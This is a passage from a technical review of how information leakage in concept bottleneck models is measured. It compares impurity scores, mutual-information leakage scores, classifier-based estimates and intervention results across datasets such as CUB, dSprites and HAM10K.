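The last two rows are disentanglement metrics, for which higher is better. The mutual information gap measures how much more information the most informative learned value carries about a concept than the second most informative one. DCI disentanglement measures how exclusively each value helps to predict a single concept. OIS and NIS both rose significantly. DCI disentanglement fell by half a point, and the mutual information gap and two other disentanglement metrics showed no significant change.

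The mutual information gap probably failed because of how the researchers estimated it. They sorted the values into 20 bins, each about 0.05 wide, so all 16 parts of a range fell into the same bin and the code was lost. An accurate estimate would have given a gap of 0, because every impure value contains complete information about every concept. The researchers note that such estimates are sensitive to their settings, and cite this as a reason to use the AUC of a trained network instead.

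But a trained network can also miss a code, and the helper networks here missed most of it. Any two of the five concepts agree 58% of the time, so one true label predicts another with an AUC of 0.58. Perfect helper networks would have raised all 20 off-diagonal entries from 0.58 to 1, giving an OIS of (2/5) × √20 × 0.42, or about 75%, more than three times the measured 22.58%. For NIS, perfect classifiers would have given about 91% instead of 72.36%. Each of the 16 parts is only 0.003 wide, and a small network trained for 25 epochs probably can't separate them. A low score may therefore mean only that the helper networks did not find the code.

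Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues varied the size of the helper networks on dSprites. The scores barely changed once the hidden layers had at least 32 units for OIS and 16 for NIS, so the default size is adequate for those models, whose codes may have been much coarser.

The OIS of the clean values should be 0, so the 4.69% is probably estimation error. OIS squares the differences, so errors in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. If every entry is off by two points in either direction, OIS is 4%.

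The clean values have an NIS of 66.25% for a different reason. The other four true concepts together predict the fifth with an AUC of about 0.65, and NIS, unlike OIS, does not subtract the score that the true labels would get. Even with perfect classifiers, the clean values would have an NIS of about 63%. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call both scores robust to correlated concepts because methods ranked the same with and without correlations, but that does not make NIS values comparable across datasets.

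### What raises the scores

On trained models, both scores were generally higher with logits than with soft concepts, except that NIS did not separate the two on 3dshapes. The researchers suspect that this task is complex enough to make both kinds of model spread information over all their concept values. In concept whitening, a method that trains a network layer so that its outputs line up with named concepts, keeping a whole grid of outputs for each concept likewise gave higher impurity than reducing the grid to one number. Both results are consistent with leakage increasing when concept representations can hold more information.

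Small networks also had higher impurity. On TabularToy with independent concepts, OIS rose when the researchers shrank the hidden layers of either the concept encoder or the label predictor and kept the other at its normal size. Shrinking the encoder raised it more.

Concept accuracy also fell, which may explain part of this increase without any leakage. Suppose an encoder outputs only zeros and ones, gets each of three independent concepts right 90% of the time, and makes its mistakes at random. Each diagonal entry of the purity matrix drops from 1 to 0.9, while the other entries stay at 0.5. OIS is then (2/3) × √3 × 0.1, or about 12%, even though nothing leaks. Reporting the diagonal separately from the other entries would distinguish the two causes. The dSprites experiment in which interventions harmed only the model with the small label predictor is better evidence, because that model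 had considerably higher scores even though both models had similar concept accuracy.

The diagonal also complicates comparisons between different kinds of model. Concept whitening had OIS values at least as high as those of methods that learn concepts without concept labels. The researchers conclude that supervision alone doesn't guarantee pure concepts. For the unsupervised methods, they matched each named concept to the learned value that best predicted it, but some of these values didn't correspond well to any named concept. Such a model gets a high OIS because the value that should hold a concept lacks information about it, which is a different fault from leakage.

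### High scores for hard models

Parisini and colleagues tested both scores on hard models, which they regard as free of leakage by construction. OIS was clearly above zero on every dataset, whether or not the concepts were strongly dependent, and was about as high for hard models as for soft and logit models that leak heavily. They conclude that OIS fails a basic requirement for a measure of leakage.

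Encoder mistakes and estimation error would both produce this result without any leak. But some of the impurity may be real, because even binary values can leak information through the encoder's mistakes, and in that case zero is the wrong target for a hard model. The criticism still holds in practice, since nobody can interpret an OIS of 5% or 10% without knowing what a clean encoder with the same accuracy would score. A tester could estimate that score by adding random errors to the true labels at the encoder's error rates and computing OIS for the result.

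OIS also varies between evaluations of the same model, because the helper networks start from random weights. When Parisini and colleagues evaluated each model five times, the confidence intervals were too wide to separate models that responded very differently to interventions. Small test sets add sampling error. Their TabularToy test set had about 1,000 samples, and the default settings leave 200 of them for measuring the AUC, so a single entry at chance level has a sampling error of about four points.

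More test data would reduce this variation, as would training the helpers several times. Repeated training helps more if the tester averages the purity matrices before taking the norm, because errors in opposite directions can then cancel. OIS still has some use despite the noise, since across many models it rises with S_int on several datasets, as the next section describes.

NIS did worse. Parisini and colleagues rescaled it so that 0.5 became 0, and hard models still scored high on every dataset. One reason is that NIS has no baseline for correlated concepts, but encoder errors raise it even when the concepts are independent. With two such concepts and an encoder that gets each right 90% of the time, each value has a correlation of only 0.8 with its own concept. At thresholds of 0.8 and above, the value falls outside its own concept's niche, and the classifier uses it to predict that concept.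 This raises NIS from 0.51 for a perfect encoder to 0.59, although nothing has leaked.

In the pairs of models with equal accuracy but unequal leakage, NIS even appeared to fall as leakage rose. The way NIS chooses the niche can cause such a reversal. For example, suppose the encoder whose first value encodes the second concept used larger steps, with values of 0.01, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.99 instead of 0.01, 0.09, 0.91 and 0.99. Concept accuracy would still be 100% and the leaked information would be the same, but a helper network could read it more easily. However, the first value's correlation with the second concept would rise from 0.09 to 0.63, so at thresholds up to 0.60 it would stay in that concept's niche and be left out of the test. NIS would fall from 0.74 to 0.65, while OIS would remain 0.5. It is unclear whether this happened in the trained models, but NIS is a poor basis for choosing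 between them because it can fall as a leak becomes more obvious.

### Correct values from the wrong part of the image

A concept value can contain exactly the right information and still come from the wrong part of the image. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) tested whether encoders use only a concept's local region, the smallest set of input features that determines it. For tail colour, this would be the pixels showing the tail.

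Their first measure, locality leakage, is the largest change in a concept prediction that can be produced by altering the input outside the concept's local region. They applied it to artificial images with up to eight positions, each holding either a triangle or a square. The shapes were independent, so the other positions gave no information about the shape at a given position. Encoders with three to seven layers all predicted every concept correctly, but changes elsewhere in the image could still shift a prediction by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in the seven-layer encoders. Depth affected leakage more than the number of parameters did.

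For photographs, they covered parts of the image with black patches. In CUB, covering the body part that a concept describes changed the prediction by 0.113 on average, and covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. The encoder must therefore have inferred much about each part from the rest of the bird. The difference was larger (0.144 against 0.095) in COCO, which shows everyday scenes and has objects such as bowls and spoons as concepts.

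Raman and colleagues compared encoders of different depths on the images with two shapes, and report that OIS and NIS fail to distinguish encoders with low locality leakage from those with high. This reflects a limit on what the scores cover more than a defect in them. Both scores use ordinary test images, and an encoder can output clean values for all of these even if an artificial change to the background would mislead it. On CUB with majority-vote labels, for example, an encoder could recognise the species from the head and output that species' usual tail colour. It would reproduce the labels perfectly and have an OIS of 0, apart from estimation error.

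The researchers treat locality and leakage as separate problems. In one of their experiments, a direct connection from the input to the output did not reduce locality leakage, although other work had used such a connection to counter leakage.

Another of their measures comes closer to a test for leakage. It finds the largest difference between the predictions of a concept for two images with the same true value for that concept. In the running example, this difference is 0.08 for the first concept and 0 for the second, an average of 0.04. The measure records only the size of the difference, so the result would be the same whether the small steps encoded the second concept or nothing at all.

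### Impurity scores and interventions on CUB

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* uses both scores to support its penalty on the information in the concept values. Training with this penalty aims for a high value of

I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) − β × I(X; C),

where X is the input, Z the encoder's internal features, C the learned concept values and Y the task label. Here β is the strength of the penalty and has nothing to do with the threshold in NIS. One version of the method estimates I(X; C) directly, and the other replaces it with a bound that is easier to compute. The table gives the scores on CUB, in per cent, without the penalty and with the direct estimate. The bound gave similar results.

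| Model | OIS | OIS, penalty | NIS | NIS, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, independent | 3.77 | 3.69 | 65.15 | 64.89 |
| Hard, joint | 4.31 | 2.56 | 65.03 | 59.52 |
| Soft, joint | 4.69 | 2.00 | 66.25 | 62.31 |
| Hard, autoregressive | 3.90 | 2.72 | 62.30 | 59.96 |
| ProbCBM | 4.30 | 2.57 | 64.22 | 59.81 |
| IntCEM | 8.74 | 6.07 | 75.41 | 71.28 |

Every score fell with the penalty, though for the hard independent model the change was much smaller than the variation between runs. IntCEM had the highest scores, which fits the idea that its concept vectors can hold more extra information than single numbers can.

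The soft joint model's scores without the penalty may contain a copying error. Its OIS of 4.69 ± 0.43 and NIS of 66.25 ± 2.31 are identical to the scores Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had published for their clean hand-built values, which describe five artificial concepts unrelated to birds. All four numbers are very unlikely to match by coincidence, so the fall from 4.69 to 2.00 is weak evidence until someone recomputes the scores.

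Even at face value, OIS barely separates the soft joint model from the hard independent one (4.69 ± 0.43% against 3.77 ± 0.58%), which is consistent with Parisini and colleagues' objection. With the penalty, the soft joint model scores well below the hard independent model, whose encoder is trained without task labels and whose concept values are binary. The hard model's 3.77% may therefore come largely from encoder mistakes and estimation error, and the penalty may have reduced these in the soft model along with any leakage.

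The researchers also removed the half of the concepts that were most useful for predicting the species. The soft joint model's OIS rose to 16.29%, which they attribute to leakage making up for the missing concepts. But the hard independent model's OIS rose almost as much, from 3.77% to 14.27%. Its encoder was trained without the species labels, so it could not have learned to make up for the missing concepts, and most of the increase must have another cause.

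The paper's measurements also do not fully support its explanation for the lower scores. In some cases, ordinary CBMs retained less information about the input than the penalised models did, although the penalty is meant to reduce this information. The researchers suggest that ordinary training discards useful information along with the noise, while the penalised models keep what helps to predict the label. The strength of the penalty also made little difference. Across six values of β from 0.1 to 0.9, the soft joint model's species accuracy on CUB stayed between 72.2% and 72.9%. The penalised models may well be better, but it is unclear whether compressing the input is the reason.

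The impurity scores agree with the intervention results for the soft joint model. Without the penalty, its accuracy dipped partway through the corrections, and with the penalty it rose steadily. The paper also reports an average accuracy over each curve, 54.4% without the penalty and about 65% with it. The 65% average can't come from the steadily rising curve described in the text, because the penalised models identify about 73% of the birds before any correction, and a rising curve can't average less than its starting point. The averages may come from different training runs or use a different scale.

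The hard independent model has a slightly lower OIS than the soft joint model, which suggests that it should respond at least as well to corrections, but the hard models gained little from the first few. One likely reason is that a hard model passes on each mistake as a 0 or 1, while a soft model may give an uncertain concept a value near 0.5. Correcting one group of attributes leaves many such 0-or-1 mistakes in the others, which can still lead to the wrong species. The hard models' high accuracy near the end of the curve fits their low impurity scores better, because few of the encoder's mistakes remain by then.

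## Scores based on mutual information

OIS and NIS can miss leaked information about the task label, and both depend on how well small helper networks learn to predict from the concept values. Parisini and colleagues proposed two scores that need no helper networks. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) measures extra information about the label in the learned concept values, and the interconcept leakage score (ICL) measures extra information that those values share with one another.

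Both scores use entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable's value:

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among four equally likely values has 2 bits. Mutual information, I(A; B), is H(A) − H(A|B), where H is entropy. Unlike a correlation coefficient, it detects relationships of any shape. In the running example, the first concept's value has a correlation of 0.09 with the label, but their mutual information is 1 bit because the value determines the label.

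### How CTL and ICL work

For a single concept i, the concepts-task leakage score is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y)] / H(Y)).

Dividing by H(Y) expresses the extra information as a share of the label's entropy, so the score lies between 0 and 1. If the difference is negative, the learned value contains less information about the label than the true value does. Parisini and colleagues take this as a sign of a poorly learned concept rather than leakage, so the formula sets negative differences to zero. A model's CTL is the average over its concepts.

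For a pair of concepts i and j, the interconcept leakage score is

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(Ĉᵢ; Ĉⱼ) / √(H(Ĉᵢ) H(Ĉⱼ)) − I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ) / √(H(Cᵢ) H(Cⱼ))).

Two discrete variables cannot share more information than the smaller of their entropies, so each fraction lies between 0 and 1. A model's ICL is the average over all pairs of different concepts.

In the running example, CTL is 1 for the first concept and 0 for the second, so the model's CTL is 0.5, and its ICL is 0. If the small steps encode the second concept instead of the label, CTL is 0 and the two values share 1 bit. The entropy is 2 bits for the first value and 1 bit for the second, so ICL is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

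ICL can also be positive when neither value carries information about the other's concept. Suppose both values in the running example encoded the label in their small steps. They would then share 1 bit, and ICL would be 0.5, even though they leak information only about the label.

Setting negative differences to zero keeps ordinary encoder mistakes from looking like leakage. An encoder that gets three independent concepts right 90% of the time and errs at random has an OIS of about 12%, but its CTL and ICL are both 0. Parisini and colleagues likewise found that neither score differed significantly from zero on trained hard models, whether the concepts were weakly or strongly dependent.

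Encoder mistakes can also hide a leak. In the error-prone encoder from the discussion of interventions, the true concept carries 0.53 bits about the label. Some of the learned values encode the label, but the encoder makes so many mistakes that the learned value carries only 0.45 bits. The difference is negative, so CTL is 0 even though the model leaks.

CTL is an average over concepts, so it doesn't show how their leakage adds up. The binary concept with 95% accuracy described earlier has a CTL of 0.007. A model with a hundred such concepts has the same CTL, although their combined leakage raises its task accuracy from 50% to about 84%. The scale of CTL also depends on the number of classes. The species label in CUB has an entropy of about 7.6 bits, so a concept value that leaks one bit about the species has a CTL of only 0.13.

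Parisini and colleagues use the scores mainly to compare models. They conclude that one model leaks more if both its scores are clearly higher, or if one is clearly higher and the other is about the same. If one score is higher and the other lower, they draw no conclusion. The scores for single concepts also show where the leakage is. In their two dSprites models with equal accuracy, one concept leaked about as much in both models, while others leaked much more in one.

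### Estimating mutual information from samples

The formulas assume known probabilities, but a tester has only a sample of concept values. Parisini and colleagues use the Kraskov–Stögbauer–Grassberger estimator, which works with distances between samples. For each sample, it finds the third-nearest neighbour, where the distance between two samples is the larger of their differences in A and in B. It then counts how many samples lie within that distance in A alone (n_A) and in B alone (n_B). With N samples, the estimate is

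I(A; B) ≈ ψ(3) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_A + 1) + ψ(n_B + 1)],

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. If A and B are unrelated, many samples that are close in A are far apart in B. The counts are then large and the estimate is near zero. If A determines B, samples that are close in A are also close in B, so the counts are small and the estimate is high.

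The estimator's neighbourhoods are smaller where samples are dense, so it can find codes that fixed bins miss. In the hand-built concept values that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used to test OIS, the code used steps of 0.003, and bins 0.05 wide lost it completely. With 3,000 samples, each step contains about 94 on average, so a sample's three nearest neighbours would usually come from the same step and the code would be detectable.

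The standard estimator is meant for continuous variables, but true concepts and labels have only a few distinct values, so the nearest neighbours are often identical and the distance is zero. Such data need a modified version of the estimator or a little added noise. ICL also divides by the entropies of the learned values. The continuous counterpart of entropy can be zero or negative (it is −1 bit for a value spread evenly between 0 and 0.5), so the result depends on how the software treats continuous values. CTL avoids this problem because it divides only by the entropy of the label.

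Estimates of mutual information also become more biased as the number of dimensions grows. If we subtracted the estimate for a single true label from the estimate for a 16-dimensional vector, the difference would reflect both leakage and this bias. Parisini and colleagues therefore do not apply CTL and ICL to the vectors in concept embedding models, and use other quantities to compare these models.

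### How well the scores agree with interventions

To test the scores, Parisini and colleagues checked whether they rise with S_int, which measures how far a model falls short of a reference predictor when both receive true concepts. They used the three synthetic datasets, each in one version with weakly correlated or independent concepts and one with strongly correlated concepts. They added CUB and HAM10K, a set of skin lesion images with 18 concepts, where the task is to tell benign lesions from malignant ones. On each dataset they trained soft and logit models with six to nine values of λ, five times each, and evaluated every score five times per model. The table gives the correlations with S_int:

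| Dataset | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy, weakly correlated | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| TabularToy, strongly correlated | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites, independent | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites, strongly correlated | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| 3dshapes, independent | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| 3dshapes, strongly correlated | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| CUB | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| HAM10K | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

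CTL has a higher correlation than OIS on all eight, and it is the only score whose correlation is statistically significant every time. ICL is slightly behind OIS on both versions of dSprites and on 3dshapes with correlated concepts, so the researchers' claim that both of their scores systematically outperform OIS is true only of CTL. With only 12 to 18 combinations of λ and concept form per dataset, such small differences are weak evidence that one score is better than another. The advantage over OIS is large on TabularToy, CUB and HAM10K, and negligible on 3dshapes with independent concepts.

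S_int is an imperfect measure of leakage. It is 0 in the running example despite the leak, and it can be positive without any leakage if the label predictor does not use an unreliable concept or receives unfamiliar values. Even a perfect leakage score would therefore not correlate perfectly with S_int, and a correlation of 0.49 may reflect faults in either the score or S_int. S_int is also a difference in task accuracy, which may favour CTL over ICL.

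The study also varied λ, which affects more than leakage. A low λ makes the concepts less accurate, which can raise S_int without a leak. Part of each correlation may come from this shared dependence on λ, so the table does not show how well the scores would rank models trained with the same λ. The three pairs of models with nearly equal concept and task accuracy add useful evidence, because CTL and ICL identified the model with the worse intervention score in each pair.

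### What makes models leak

Parisini and colleagues then used CTL and ICL to study four causes of leakage.

**Weak concept supervision.** Both scores fell as λ rose, but they levelled off above zero, at a minimum that depended on the dataset and the form of the concepts. On TabularToy, with λ at 10, 20 or 50, only three of five training runs reached a task accuracy above 90%. On 3dshapes, leakage in soft models rose again at very high λ, to well above its minimum. A developer who wants little leakage therefore has to search for a suitable range of λ rather than choose the largest value.

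**Concept values that can hold too much information.** On every dataset, logit models' lowest leakage was higher than soft models', and raising λ reduced leakage less in logit models. At low λ, the two kinds leaked about equally, so the form of the concept values mattered most when concept supervision was strong.

**Incomplete concept sets.** The researchers removed one of three concepts from TabularToy, two of five from dSprites, two of six from 3dshapes, 90 of 112 from CUB and eight of 18 from HAM10K, then trained soft models with low, medium and high λ. Predictors trained on the true values of the remaining concepts reached task accuracies between 65.5% and 84.0%, compared with almost 100% on the full sets. Leakage was higher with the reduced set in 14 of the 15 comparisons. When concepts were missing, the soft models' task accuracy hardly changed with a low λ but dropped with a high λ,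 as one would expect if leaked information had been replacing the missing concepts.

The dSprites experiment with a small label predictor had already suggested that leakage can occur when the label predictor is too simple. To test this, Parisini and colleagues gave soft models a linear label predictor and added nonlinear terms to the tasks. A linear predictor trained on the true concepts then reached 68.7% on TabularToy, 80.7% on dSprites and 85.9% on 3dshapes, instead of 100%. Leakage was higher on the nonlinear tasks in seven of nine comparisons, and a high λ generally did not remove the difference.

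The TabularToy result is puzzling because a linear predictor can represent the formula printed for the new task. The label is 1 if c₁ + c₂ + c₃ − c₁c₂ is at least 2, which happens exactly when the third concept is present along with at least one of the others. The linear rule c₁ + c₂ + 2c₃ > 2.5 gives the same labels. Either the experiment used a different formula or the predictor was poorly trained, so the other two datasets are better evidence for this cause.

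An incomplete concept set and an overly simple label predictor are hard to tell apart from the scores, since both increase leakage and lower the accuracy of the reference predictor. Parisini and colleagues therefore advise training several predictors on the true concepts, from a linear one to more flexible ones. If a flexible predictor succeeds where the linear one fails, the linear one was too simple. If none succeeds, the concepts probably don't contain enough information, and the researchers would then reconsider whether the task suits a CBM.

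### Measuring leakage with two classifiers

CTL measures one concept at a time, so it cannot detect information that only a combination of values reveals. Makonnen and colleagues instead estimate the leakage of all the concepts together, which Ragkousis and Parbhoo defined as I(Y; Ĉ | C). This equals H(Y|C) minus H(Y|Ĉ, C).

They train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts, and another to predict it from the true and learned concepts together. They estimate each entropy as the average of −log p on test data, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. In the running example, the classifier with only the true concepts gives each label a probability of 0.5, so its average is 1 bit. The other classifier can use the code to reach 0 bits, so the estimated leakage is 1 bit. Because the method relies on probabilities, they first calibrate both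 classifiers by temperature scaling, which raises or lowers the confidence of all their predictions without changing which label is most likely.

The invented models in this table show where the measures disagree, assuming perfect estimates:

| Model | CTL | ICL | I(Y; Ĉ \| C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.5 | 0 | 1 bit |
| First value encodes the second concept | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Same code, and the label equals the second concept | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0 |
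| Code split between both values | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Error-prone encoder (one concept) | 0 | – | 0.19 bits |

In one example of the split code, the small steps in the first value record a random feature of the image, such as whether the background is light, and the small steps in the second record whether that feature matches the label. Neither value alone gives any information about the label, and the two values are independent, but together they determine the label. CTL and ICL are both 0, while the conditional measure equals the full bit.

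The conditional measure also detects the error-prone encoder's leak. Its second classifier also receives the true concept, so the encoder's mistakes can't cancel the leaked information.

However, the measure cannot detect any leak when the true concepts determine the label, as in the third row, because H(Y|C) is then zero. This applies to the original versions of TabularToy, dSprites and 3dshapes, and to CUB with majority-vote labels. CTL can still detect leakage there, since it measures whether a single value carries more information about the label than its own concept does.

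Makonnen and colleagues tested the measure on artificial data with concept values that they constructed themselves. Some input features determined the true concepts. The constructed values also contained information from the remaining features, and the label depended on both the true concepts and this other information. Assigning more features to the true concepts left fewer to leak. The researchers varied the number of samples (from 500 to 10,000), features and concepts, as well as the noise, with 30 levels of leakage in each setting.

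In nearly all settings, the estimates fell as the intended leakage fell, but how steadily they fell depended on the classifier. XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, was the most stable. A small neural network did reasonably well when there was little noise. Random forests, which average many separately trained trees, often gave nearly the same estimate at every level of leakage. They also often gave negative estimates, although true leakage can't be negative. This can happen when the classifier with more inputs overfits and predicts new data worse than the one with fewer.

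The tests check only whether the estimates move in the right direction, not whether they give the right number of bits. The estimate is too low if the classifier given the learned concepts fails to detect a code in them, and too high if the classifier given only the true concepts is poorly trained.

In a preliminary experiment, the researchers also trained soft joint CBMs on their artificial data. Estimated leakage fell as λ rose, regardless of the number of concepts, which agrees with the results for CTL and ICL. They suggest dividing the measure by I(Y; X | C), the information about the label that the input adds to the true concepts. This would give the share of the available information that leaks.

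### Classifiers restricted to the least relevant concepts

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* turns the gap between learned and true concepts into a score called LEAK. It is calculated as follows:

1. Sort the k concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the task label, starting with the weakest.
2. Train a linear classifier on the learned values of the first concept in this order, and another on its true labels.
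3. Subtract the second classifier's F1 score from the first's. F1 combines precision (how many of the predicted positives are correct) and recall (how many of the actual positives the classifier finds).
4. Repeat with the first two concepts, the first three and so on, until all k are included.
5. Set negative gaps to zero, average the gaps and divide by the largest average that the true concepts leave room for, so that the maximum is 1.

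A linear classifier may miss part of a nonlinear code such as the one in the running example, but this matters less for the models in the study because their label predictors are also linear.

The study looked at models that learn their concepts from foundation models, large networks trained on broad collections of images and text, which avoids the cost of human annotation. LaBo uses similarity scores from CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions, directly as its concept values. Label-free CBMs train an encoder to reproduce such scores. VLG-CBM learns from the labels of Grounding DINO, which locates described objects in images. A simpler baseline learns from the yes-or-no answers of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images.

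There were three tasks: finding red pill-shaped objects in Shapes3d, which consists of computer-generated pictures; predicting the gender label of celebrities from 39 other attributes in CelebA; and identifying species in CUB. The table gives the LEAK scores, with an ordinary CBM trained on human labels for comparison:

| Model | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
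| LLaVA baseline | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| LaBo | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

No source of concepts was consistently best. VLG-CBM had the lowest score on Shapes3d, but it predicted the label barely better than chance there, so it had little information to leak. On CelebA, every model outperformed the true concepts even when the classifiers received all 39, so the learned values contained information that the full concept set lacked. In the ordinary CBM, the attributes "big lips" and "bald" appeared to account for most of the leakage, while LaBo leaked a little through every concept.

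The LLaVA baseline's near-maximal score on CelebA may be partly due to how the researchers collected its concept labels. Their prompt told LLaVA the image's class before asking whether a concept was present. LLaVA could therefore use the gender label to answer a question about lipstick or a beard, and the encoder would then have learned from concept labels that already contained information about the class.

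The low scores on CUB are weak evidence that little leaked. The true attributes are majority votes, and a few dozen of them identify most species. The learned concepts can't be more informative than that, so most of the gaps count as zero. The label-free CBM predicted species about as well as the ordinary CBM (F1 of 0.68 against 0.69) with much less accurate concepts, so its values must have contained information about the species from outside the named attributes. One likely source is the image network, which had already been trained on CUB. The sorting is also hard to interpret on CUB, because a correlation with the label requires numbering the 200 species in an arbitrary order.

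*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) reports an intervention experiment on CUB that points to a different conclusion about label-free models. The experiment used 25 species and the original per-image annotations. When true values replaced all the predicted concepts, the accuracy of a label-free CBM fell from 84.8% to 44.5%, while that of a CBM trained on the human annotations rose from 39.6% to 70.6%. The true concepts therefore allowed much higher accuracy than the label-free model achieved with them. These figures come from a single training run. The experiment also encoded the true values for the label-free model as the 5th and 95th percentiles of its scores, so unfamiliar values may explain part of the fall.

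### A low score for a model that bypasses its concepts

The main contribution of Skirzyński and colleagues is a set of artificial tasks in which the experimenter controls the concepts. One task uses pictures of two types of robot, which are defined by several body parts, including whether the feet are pointed or flat. They trained four kinds of model on 12 concepts, six of which stood for particular foot shapes. Four other foot shapes appeared only in the test pictures, so all six foot concepts were false for 40% of the test robots, and the concepts could not express whether those robots had pointed feet.

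They calculated CTL and ICL for one training run of each model. They also replaced predicted concepts with the model's own predictions rounded to "present" or "absent", and measured the change in accuracy on the affected robots over ten runs:

| Model | CTL | ICL | Change after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.0 points |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 | −18.0 points |
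| Probabilistic CBM | 0.108 | 0.041 | −17.7 points |
| Energy-based CBM | 0.002 | 0.000 | −6.0 points |

The energy-based CBM has by far the lowest scores because its concept values don't need to carry extra information about the label. It learns to score how well an image, a set of concepts and a label fit together, and until someone corrects a concept, it predicts the label from the image rather than its concepts. After a correction, it predicts the label from the concepts instead, which may be why it loses 6 points even when the "corrections" are its own predictions.

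The ordinary CBM shows the opposite mismatch. Its CTL is well above that of the energy-based model, so its concept values appear to contain extra information about the label, possibly because the encoder gives slightly different values to pointed and flat feet of unfamiliar shapes, while the true foot concepts are all 0. But the label predictor was trained on true concepts, so it could not have learned to use these differences, and rounding the predicted concepts did not reduce its accuracy. CTL measures the information in the concept values, whether or not the label predictor uses it.

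## Leaky models that improve when given true concepts

Unlike ordinary CBMs, concept embedding models (CEMs) still pass information from the input to the label predictor after someone has corrected every concept. Hybrid models, which combine ordinary concept values with a side channel, do too. Both kinds of model can leak heavily and still become more accurate with each correction.

### What an intervention leaves in place

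In a CEM, an intervention changes only the probability p that weights a concept's "present" and "absent" vectors. The concept loss also applies only to p, so both vectors can contain other information that helps to predict the label, and correcting the concept does not remove that information.

Suppose a CEM handles the running example with the "present" vector (1, y) and the "absent" vector (0, y) for the first concept, where y is the task label the encoder infers from the image. Every mixture of these vectors is (p, y), so the label predictor can get the label from the second entry whatever p is. Task accuracy is 100% before and after the intervention. If the displayed probability p is always correct and exactly 0 or 1, neither binarizing it nor calculating its CTL reveals the leak.

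Intervening on a hybrid model's concepts leaves its side channel unchanged, so if one unit of that channel encodes the label, task accuracy again stays at 100%.

S_int can therefore be negative. In the running example, the reference predictor reaches 50% with the true concepts and both of these models reach 100%, so S_int is −50 points. If the reference is well trained, a clearly negative S_int is evidence that the label predictor receives information from outside the concepts. But when the concepts determine the label, the reference is close to 100%, and a CEM that gets the label from its vectors has an S_int of about 0, like a clean model. This is one way the CEMs that Parisini and colleagues tested could leak severely and still have an S_int of 0.

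### Interventions during training

In these two examples the label predictor doesn't need the concepts at all, so correcting them would change nothing. CEM training uses random interventions, called RandInt, to make the model respond to corrections. At each training step, RandInt replaces each predicted concept with its true label with probability p_int, typically 0.25. The probabilistic model ProbCBM uses 0.5.

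*Concept Embedding Models* (2022), which introduced CEMs, reports that raising p_int slightly lowers task accuracy on validation data but greatly improves the response to interventions. Without RandInt, CEMs usually respond only mildly to interventions.

*Learning to Receive Help* (2023) criticises RandInt for penalising a wrong label equally however many concepts are already correct, and for treating all concepts as equally likely to need correction. Its model, the IntCEM, learns to choose the next concept to correct while it learns to predict concepts and labels. Training incorporates the intervention test by simulating sequences of corrections, and it penalises a wrong label more heavily after a longer sequence.

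### Three kinds of leakage in concept embedding models

Parisini and colleagues looked for leakage in the mixed vectors themselves. Because CTL and ICL are unsuitable for vectors, the researchers used simpler measures that do not subtract the true concepts' information. To measure concepts-task leakage, they averaged I(vector; Y) / H(Y) over all concepts. Across CEMs and datasets, task accuracy was closely associated with this average but did not correlate with concept accuracy.

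They also cite an earlier result on CUB, where removing up to 90% of the concepts left a CEM's task accuracy essentially unchanged. A model that depended on its concepts would lose much of its accuracy. The removal result is stronger evidence than the association, because without a baseline the average also includes information that the true concepts contain.

To assess interconcept leakage, the researchers measured how much information each vector contains about the true values of other concepts. This leakage increased with both the concept supervision weight λ and p_int, whereas stronger supervision usually reduces leakage in ordinary CBMs. Meanwhile, CTL and ICL for the displayed probabilities fell. The researchers conclude that stronger supervision moves the extra information from the probabilities into the vectors, where a person reading the probabilities can't see it.

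Correlated concepts could explain part of the increase. Even without leakage, a vector that identifies its own concept more reliably also carries more information about any concept correlated with it. This effect should be small on the weakly correlated version of TabularToy, where a true concept label removes only about 2% of the uncertainty about another concept. The vectors there still formed visible clusters according to the other concepts' values.

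The last kind, alignment leakage, can occur only in models trained with interventions. A vector is aligned if it matches the true concept, so the "present" vector is aligned for images with the concept and the "absent" vector for images without it. A correct intervention always selects the aligned vector. The model can therefore improve its results under intervention by putting better information about the label into aligned vectors than into unaligned ones.

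Suppose a CEM wrongly gives "black wings" a low probability in a photograph of a crow, and the concept's "present" vector contains a good guess at the species while its "absent" vector contains a poor one. Correcting the concept gives the label predictor the better guess, which improves the prediction even if the label predictor has learned nothing about which birds have black wings.

To measure this, Parisini and colleagues subtract the label information in the unaligned vectors from the label information in the aligned ones. They do this separately for "present" and "absent" vectors and add the results, which gives a score between −2 and 2. The score was clearly above zero on TabularToy and CUB, especially with high λ and p_int. The effect did not appear on dSprites, 3dshapes or HAM10K.

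The difference may be a by-product of training rather than a special strategy. When the predicted concept is right, or RandInt replaces it with the true value, the aligned vector dominates the mixture. The task loss therefore trains the "present" vector mostly on images that have the concept, so this vector may contain poor information about other images.

### When leakage might be benign

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. If the concepts are incomplete, the label predictor needs information from outside them to be accurate. It then matters whether the model can use this information and still improve when its concepts are corrected.

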